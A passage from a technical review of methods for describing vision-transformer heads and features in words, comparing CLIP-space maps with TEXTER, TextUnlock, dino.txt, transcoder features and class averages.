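The decomposition outperforms the other methods in every encoder tested, so this finding carries over from CLIP. Its margin over Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method is similar in DeiT and CLIP, and smaller in DINO. On a third measure, mean average precision, it leads in DINO by only 81.1 to 80.8. The wide margins in Swin and MaxViT come mostly from GradCAM's poor performance there. The published results don't include DINOv2.

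Like single heat maps, these scores are weak evidence about the maps into CLIP space, because marking whatever the heads attend to may be enough to find the one labelled object in each image. Gandelsman and colleagues found that CLIP's raw attention weights scored 43.8, about 11 points below the decomposition, so the text direction does help in CLIP. There is no such figure for the other encoders, where the gain from the text could be larger or smaller.

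Results from another study suggest that raw attention may be a strong alternative to translation in encoders trained without language. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, used DINOv2's method to train vision transformers on ImageNet without labels, then averaged the last layer's attention maps over the heads. With no text and no map into CLIP space, these averages scored 63.7 on the same ImageNet segmentation set in a Large model and 68.3 in a Base model. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for DINO and DeiT because the networks differ and Nozawa and colleagues added register tokens, extra tokens that clean up the attention maps. But an encoder can evidently locate objects well without translation. Translation makes it possible to ask for one object by name, an ability that only images with several labelled objects could test.

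### Heads that specialise by position

Nozawa and colleagues mainly study a kind of specialisation that didn't come up in the work on CLIP. When they averaged each last-layer head's attention over ImageNet's validation images, most heads in a model with standard DINOv2 training concentrated on the centre of the picture. The heads could still do different things, because ImageNet photographs usually have their main object in the middle, so even a head that picks out fur would look centred. Nozawa and colleagues say that the heads of standard DINOv2 already specialise by content, but in one of their example images, of a box of doughnuts, every head attended at least partly to the box.

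They added two losses to make heads divide up the image, and both use a random rectangle in each training picture:

- **Inside-focus loss:** The teacher network sees only the contents of the rectangle. The student sees the whole picture, but keeps only the heads that attend most to the rectangle. It has to match the teacher's output.
- **Outside-focus loss:** The teacher sees the picture with the rectangle masked. The student again sees everything, and keeps only the heads that attend most to the area outside.

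With both losses, different heads came to attend to different parts of the picture. Segmentation scores rose from 63.7 to 67.3 in the Large model and from 68.3 to 69.3 in the Base model. Neither loss alone raised the Large model's score by more than 0.3 points. ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.6% to 81.8% with a linear classifier, and from 81.7% to 80.3% when the label was taken from the most similar training images. Nozawa and colleagues suggest that attending to many regions doesn't suit a task with one central object.

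The models trained with and without the new losses had the same architecture and images, and neither used captions, yet their heads divided up the work differently. So the training objective can create specialised heads without language. Captions may still play a part in CLIP's heads for letters or colours, since dividing an image by position is different from dividing it by property.

The models from this study would also help explain why DINOv2 depends on its last few layers while DINO doesn't. The standard version was trained with DINOv2's objective on ImageNet. If removing its last few layers destroyed its accuracy, the objective would be the likely cause, whereas the training images would be if accuracy fell gradually as layers were removed.

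Heads that specialise by position would be hard to describe by mapping them into CLIP space, because captions rarely mention position in the frame. A head that always reads the top of the picture would often write something about skies, ceilings and treetops, and TextSpan might label it "sky". That label would fit many of the head's outputs but miss what sets it apart. Comparing the label with the head's average attention map, which shows where the head reads, would reveal the mistake, and this check needs no map into CLIP space.

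## Describing an encoder without mapping its component vectors into CLIP space

An average attention map shows where a head attends but doesn't describe in words what the head writes. Several methods produce verbal descriptions without fitting a separate map for each component. Some describe one decision of a classifier, and others describe the whole representation or features that another network extracts from the encoder, but few describe heads.

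### Turning the part of interest into an image

A map fitted on whole images can mistranslate the vector of a single head. TEXTER, the method that *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* proposes, gives the map an image instead. It explains single decisions of a classifier. In the paper's opening example, a classifier recognises a cat, and the single map of Moayeri and colleagues yields the word "cushions", because the whole representation covers the whole photograph. TEXTER yields "whisker spots". It works in four steps:

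1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the encoder's final representations. This small network rewrites a vector as a weighted sum of directions from a long learned list, using only some of them each time. The directions are called features. TEXTER's list is eight times as long as the vector, and a tenth of the features may be active at once.
2. Score how much each feature contributed to the predicted class, and keep the top six.
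3. Generate an image that activates those six features as strongly as possible. The optimisation takes 512 steps and adjusts only the phases of the image's frequencies, which keeps the result closer to a natural image.
4. Cut six patches from the generated image, run each through the encoder and the single affine map, and return the three phrases with the highest average similarity. The 130 candidate phrases come from a language model that receives the class name (100) and a vision-language model that also views the photograph (30).

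The scores in step 2 come from Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient of the class score $F_c$ along a straight path from a zero vector to the actual feature values $z$:

$$s_j = z_j\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial z_j}\!\left(\tfrac{m}{M}z\right),\qquad M=100$$

If the classification layer is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere on the path, so the score is the feature's value times the inner product of its direction with the class vector, much like the direct contribution of a head.

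The researchers checked the generated images by classifying them and counting how often the result matched the original prediction. The table gives the share of matches over 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Encoder | Features are raw coordinates | Features come from the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| ViT | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

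The paper attributes the gap to the entangled representations of transformers. The arbitrary axes of a transformer's final vector may also contribute. A ResNet sets each negative coordinate to zero, which gives each coordinate some meaning of its own, but nothing comparable fixes the axes of a ViT's output. Recovering the class is a lenient test. For the ViT, the class scores of the generated image and the photograph have a cosine similarity of only 0.44.

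The evidence for the phrases is weaker. On ImageNet with DINO ViT-S/8, the similarity between TEXTER's phrases and the generated images, measured with a CLIP model, was 0.234, against 0.224 for the single map applied to the photograph and 0.226 for random phrases from the same list. But TEXTER chose its phrases to match those generated images, so this comparison favors it. When the phrases are compared with the original photographs instead, the single map scores higher, at 0.318 against 0.310 for TEXTER.

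A third, fairer test uses a segmentation model to mark the region that matches each phrase. The researchers then either reveal that region on a blank image or delete it from the photograph. If the phrase is good, revealing its region should raise the class score and deleting it should lower the score.

| Phrases for DINO ViT-S/8 | Region revealed (higher is better) | Region deleted (lower is better) |
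|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.432 | 0.319 |
| Single map on the photograph | 0.447 | 0.328 |
| TEXTER | 0.470 | 0.293 |

TEXTER does slightly better, but according to the paper, the test can't separate phrases whose regions overlap, such as "cat body" and "striped pattern". The descriptions also depend partly on the list of candidate phrases. For a photograph of a box turtle, the phrase assigned to DINO ViT-S/8 was "burrowing behavior", which a language model may have supplied from its knowledge of turtles.

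TEXTER describes six features per decision but doesn't describe heads. A researcher could adapt it to heads by taking the main axis of a head's output, generating one image for each end of the axis, and describing both images through the single map. The head's own vector would never pass through the map. The generated images would still have to resemble the images used to fit the map, and each axis would need its own optimisation. The paper doesn't try this.

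### Reading a classifier through its class names

TEXTER still takes its words from CLIP. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) object to relying on CLIP. They argue that a model mapped into CLIP space has to be interpreted by CLIP's notion of similarity, which comes close to replacing it with a CLIP model. The description may also pick up CLIP's biases, such as its tendency to judge a picture by the text written in it, which a description of DINO could then wrongly include. They add that this mapping discards the classifier's own output, the probability it gives to each class.

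Their method, TextUnlock, keeps that output as its target. It freezes the classifier and an ordinary text encoder, MiniLM, which learned from pairs of texts without any images. The text encoder turns "an image of a goldfish" and the corresponding phrase for every other class into vectors $u_1,\dots,u_K$ of 384 numbers. A small network with three layers then maps the image representation to a vector $\tilde f$ in the same space, and training minimises

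$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{K} o_i\,\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad s_i=\cos(\tilde f,u_i)$$

where $o_i$ is the probability that the original classifier gives to class $i$. Training uses ImageNet's images but not their labels, and one consumer graphics card is enough. Afterwards, any word that the text encoder can embed has a similarity to any image.

Sammani and colleagues applied this method to 40 classifiers, and accuracy fell by about 0.2 points on average. The base-size DINOv2, which already had an ImageNet classifier, rose from 84.22% to 84.40%, while Swin Base fell from 83.58% to 83.22%. The method therefore preserves the classifier's choices well.

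It is less clear that the words describe what the encoder detects. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.70 for "tiger", 0.25 for "tabby cat" and 0.05 for "school bus". The network learns to place the photograph near "tiger" and "tabby cat". A text encoder probably puts "stripes" near both, so the photograph scores high for "stripes". But a second classifier that recognised tigers only by the jungle behind them could give the same probabilities, and the photograph would again score high for "stripes". With 1,000 class vectors in a space of 384 dimensions, the probabilities almost completely determine where the network should place the photograph, so the words can add little information to them.

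Two of the paper's examples fit this reading. Words for the bird "drake" included "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the text encoder associates the name mainly with a musician. Sammani and colleagues report that such errors make up about 0.01% of the total class score, and that they are rarer with a word list made for ImageNet. For the class "dumbbell", the top phrase was "lift arm on the side", which they connect to a known bias in the training pictures, most of which show an arm lifting the dumbbell. But a text encoder could link dumbbells to lifting arms without any pictures, so the phrase alone can't show that the classifier relies on arms.

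They also turn each classifier into a concept bottleneck, a model that first scores an image for a list of concepts and then computes the classes from those scores. If $C$ holds the text vectors of 20,000 common English words and $U$ those of the classes, the class scores are

$$S=\tilde f\,C^\top C\,U^\top$$

DINOv2 keeps 82.6% accuracy in this form, even though the word list excludes the class names and their synonyms. However, the formula reproduces the original decisions whenever $C^\top C$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Replacing the words with 20,000 random directions would make $C^\top C$ close to such a multiple, so high accuracy doesn't show that the right words are active.

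Interventions on the words are more informative. Sammani and colleagues took ten ImageNet classes, wrote five relevant concepts for each, and set the scores of those concepts to zero. DINOv2's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 78.4%. On 140 pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, reducing the scores of all concepts unrelated to birds raised accuracy from 52.9%, which is near chance, to 59.3%, a gain of nine pictures. They report no control that removes unrelated concepts of similar strength.

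TextUnlock describes only an encoder's whole representation. Its network is non-linear, so the similarity to a word doesn't split into a sum over heads. A linear network would allow this split but might be less accurate, since the smallest network tested on a ResNet-50 reached 72.5% accuracy, against 75.8% for a larger one. DINO and DINOv2 would also need a classifier before TextUnlock could be applied. If the classifier has few classes, most of the text encoder's space is unconstrained, because ten class names can constrain at most ten of its 384 dimensions.

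### Training a text encoder for the frozen model

A third approach, also used for DINOv3, is to train a text encoder for the frozen vision model. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2024) did this for the Large DINOv2 with a method called dino.txt. The method trains the text encoder from scratch with CLIP's contrastive loss on pairs of images and captions. It represents each image by its class token concatenated with the average of its patch tokens, so training also aligns individual patches with text.

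The pairs came from a pool of 2.3 billion. The team reduced the share of common captions and common kinds of image, and training covered about 3.2 billion pairs, counting repeats. Training took 19 hours on 128 A100 GPUs, and the model reached 81.4% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on the same data needed 110 hours to reach 79.0%.

A simpler version, with a smaller text encoder and only the class token, reached 78.8%, while the linear map that Gong and colleagues fitted from the Large DINOv2 into the Large CLIP model reached 70.4%. This comparison uses the same kind of encoder on both sides, unlike the one with DINOv3, but the text encoder had far more training data than the map. The simpler version did worse with a Base DINO, at 71.3%, and with MAE, an encoder trained to fill in missing pixels, at 52.3%.

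The full method also adds trainable transformer blocks on top of the frozen encoder. The table shows their effect with the rest of the method unchanged.

| Added blocks | ImageNet, zero-shot | Finding the image for a caption (COCO) | Segmentation by class name (ADE20K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 79.8% | 35.1% | 18.2 |
| one | 79.8% | 40.8% | 20.5 |
| two | 79.7% | 42.1% | 20.4 |

For describing heads, the version without added blocks is the useful one. Its text vectors lie directly in the encoder's output space, so no map is necessary. Write $T_{\text{cls}}$ and $T_{\text{patch}}$ for the two halves of a text vector, and $c_i^{(p)}$ for what component $i$ writes at patch $p$ out of $P$. With the final LayerNorm's scale frozen, the inner product of image and text splits into one term per component:

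$$\langle g,T\rangle=\sum_i\left(\langle c_i,\,T_{\text{cls}}\rangle+\Big\langle \frac1P\sum_{p}c_i^{(p)},\,T_{\text{patch}}\Big\rangle\right)$$

Every component uses the same text vectors, so two heads that write the same vector get the same label. Separate maps for each component don't guarantee this. The second term also includes what components write at the patches, as in Swin. Jose and colleagues don't decompose the encoder, so their work doesn't test these labels. With the added blocks, the heads' contributions would pass through two more layers of attention and non-linear functions, so the output would no longer be a sum of those contributions.

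Mapping into CLIP space ties a word such as "striped" to the direction that CLIP gives to striped things. Training a text encoder for DINOv2, as in dino.txt, ties the word to the direction that best separates DINOv2's vectors for images captioned "striped" from its vectors for other images. This lets a researcher describe properties that CLIP's image encoder represents poorly, but not properties that captions never mention.

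This approach can also still name a direction after something that only correlates with what the encoder detects. If an encoder detects water but not boats, training would still place the text "a boat" near the water direction. Web captions add noise too, and the team's examples include "click to enlarge" and "Certified pre-owned 2018". The team also found that a word's use in captions can differ from its meaning as a label. For example, "people" is common in captions, but "person" is rare. Choosing names closer to the model's usage raised the segmentation score by 2.1 points.

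Freezing the vision encoder seems to weaken the text encoder trained with it. On a benchmark of text tasks, this text encoder scored 4.2% lower on average than CLIP's, and removing the two blocks lowered its score by another 3.2%. The version without the blocks suits head-level reading better, but its weaker text encoder is likely to affect long descriptions more than single class names.

*DINOv3* uses the same method, including the two added transformer layers. *dinov3.seg* (2026) builds a segmentation system on the resulting model and calls the two aligned models dinov2.txt and dinov3.txt. Researchers can start from these models to describe whole images or patches. To describe attention heads, they would have to repeat the training without the added layers, and DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT would each need their own text encoder.

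### Finding features first and naming them from example images

TEXTER finds features with a sparse autoencoder but uses CLIP to name them. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) names features without mapping them into a text space. It studies how a CLIP model and the Base DINOv2 recognise icons of abstract ideas, such as a burning face for "angry".

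Their features come from transcoders. A transcoder is a wide network that learns to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input, with one hidden unit per feature:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x)\approx W_{\text{dec}}^\top z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Ding and colleagues replaced all 12 of DINOv2's MLP blocks with transcoders, each with 49,152 features, of which at most 1,024 are active for a token. The final representation kept a cosine similarity of 0.968 to the original, compared with 0.923 for CLIP. This close fit is less surprising given that a block's output has only 768 dimensions, which 1,024 active features are enough to span. A description that uses up to 1,024 features per token in each block is also long.

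The researchers name the features using GPT-5-nano, a language model that reads images. It lists words for the things visible in a large set of icons and marks which icons contain each one. The researchers then correlate each feature's activation with each word's presence, using Spearman's rank correlation. For a given icon, they drop every word for something the icon doesn't contain and keep the ten remaining words with the strongest correlations.

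Six icons show how this works:

| Icon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature activation | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contains fire | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Contains red | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |

The correlation is 0.93 for "fire" and 0.52 for "red". If the feature wrongly responds to a red flag, the filter removes "fire" and the label becomes "red". Ding and colleagues use the filter because one feature may have several meanings, but it also makes the label always fit the picture, even when the feature responds wrongly. A label that matches the icon is therefore no evidence that the name is right. The unfiltered correlations on new icons would be a better test.

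The word lists were mostly accurate. On average, human annotators found that 0.68 of the ten listed words were missing from an icon, compared with 8.36 for random lists. The correlations can still fail to distinguish things that often appear together, as can a map into CLIP space. The labels also cover only what the language model identified in icons drawn to communicate an idea.

This approach describes individual features inside MLP blocks at every depth, including the early blocks that CompAlign sums into one vector. It can also trace a feature's indirect effects through later layers, which direct contributions omit. It does not label attention heads. Training the transcoders for the two encoders took about 80 GPU-hours.

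### Class averages in place of text vectors

Tracing a circuit needs a starting point, which for CLIP is the similarity between an image and a class's text vector. DINOv2 has no text vector, so Ding and colleagues used the average representation of the class's reference images:

$$\bar v_c=\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x\in D_c}v(x),\qquad s_c(x)=\cos\big(v(x),\bar v_c\big)$$

They worked backwards from this score, giving each feature credit in proportion to its positive effect on the features after it. Their second target was the sum of the directions of the features most associated with the class, weighted by how active each feature is in the image. This target depends on the image being scored, so the class average is the cleaner choice.

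With both targets, DINOv2 resembled CLIP in how credit was spread over the layers and in the mix of feature types at each depth. The main difference appeared on icons with written words, where the paths from simple visual features to text features were much weaker in DINOv2 than in CLIP. Ding and colleagues expected this because DINOv2 was not trained on captions.

The DINOv2 circuits have less support than the CLIP ones. For CLIP, the researchers added noise to the features with the most credit, and the probability of the correct concept fell about sevenfold when the noised features accounted for half of the credit. Adding noise to the same number of random features had almost no effect. They did not run this test on DINOv2. They also report how often CLIP recognises the icons (74.3%) but give no comparable figure for DINOv2.

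Class averages can also describe heads, though the circuit study doesn't use them for this. Basile and colleagues used them to score DINOv2's heads in native space, and the same method works for any property with labelled pictures. A researcher averages the representations of the pictures with the property, subtracts the average over all pictures, and takes the inner product of each component's direct contribution with the difference.

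Subtracting the overall average from the average for striped pictures keeps a head from scoring high for writing something common to all pictures. Suppose striped pictures average (5, 1), the others average (5, −1), and the overall average is (5, 0). Head A writes (5, 0) on every picture, and head B writes (0, 1) on striped pictures and (0, −1) on the rest. Only head B distinguishes stripes, but the dot product with the raw striped average is 25 for head A and at most 1 for head B. The dot product with the difference, (0, 1), is 0 for head A, and for head B it is 1 on striped pictures and −1 on the rest.

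The direction reflects everything the labelled pictures share. If most of the striped pictures show zebras, the direction will also point towards grassland. Researchers can reduce this by choosing pictures with and without the property that otherwise look alike, which is easier for colour or pattern than for a scene. Each word needs its own labelled set, so the method can only test descriptions that researchers propose.

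### Choosing between them

| Method | What it describes | Where the words come from | What it needs | Describes heads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate maps (CompAlign) | late heads and MLP blocks | CLIP | unlabelled images | yes |
| TEXTER | six features behind one decision | phrases ranked with CLIP | a classifier, and an optimisation for every decision | no |
| TextUnlock | a classifier's output for an image | class names and a text encoder | a classifier and unlabelled images | no |
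| dino.txt | whole images and patches | captions | billions of image-caption pairs | possibly, without the added blocks |
| Transcoder features | single features in MLP blocks | words marked on example images | transcoders and annotated images | no |
| Class averages | whole images or any component | labels of picture sets | labelled pictures for every word | yes |

Mapped contributions remain the better choice for describing the heads of a vision model that has no text encoder when the researcher doesn't yet know which words to look for. Fitting the maps takes one pass over 50,000 unlabelled images, and the researcher can then try any text without refitting them. None of the other methods allows this for DINO or MaxViT without captions or labels.

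The maps are most useful for shortlisting components. For example, one could use feature scores to pick the ten DINO components that seem most related to pattern, then check them in native space with class averages from a few hundred labelled pictures. If the property is known in advance and labelled pictures exist, class averages alone are enough.

For DeiT, Swin and MaxViT, questions about ImageNet classes don't need a map either, since they can be answered more directly with the classifier's own vectors. Of the five encoders, only DINOv2 already has a text encoder. Training a version without the added blocks could be worthwhile for many studies of DINOv2's heads, but the separate maps take far less work for a single study.
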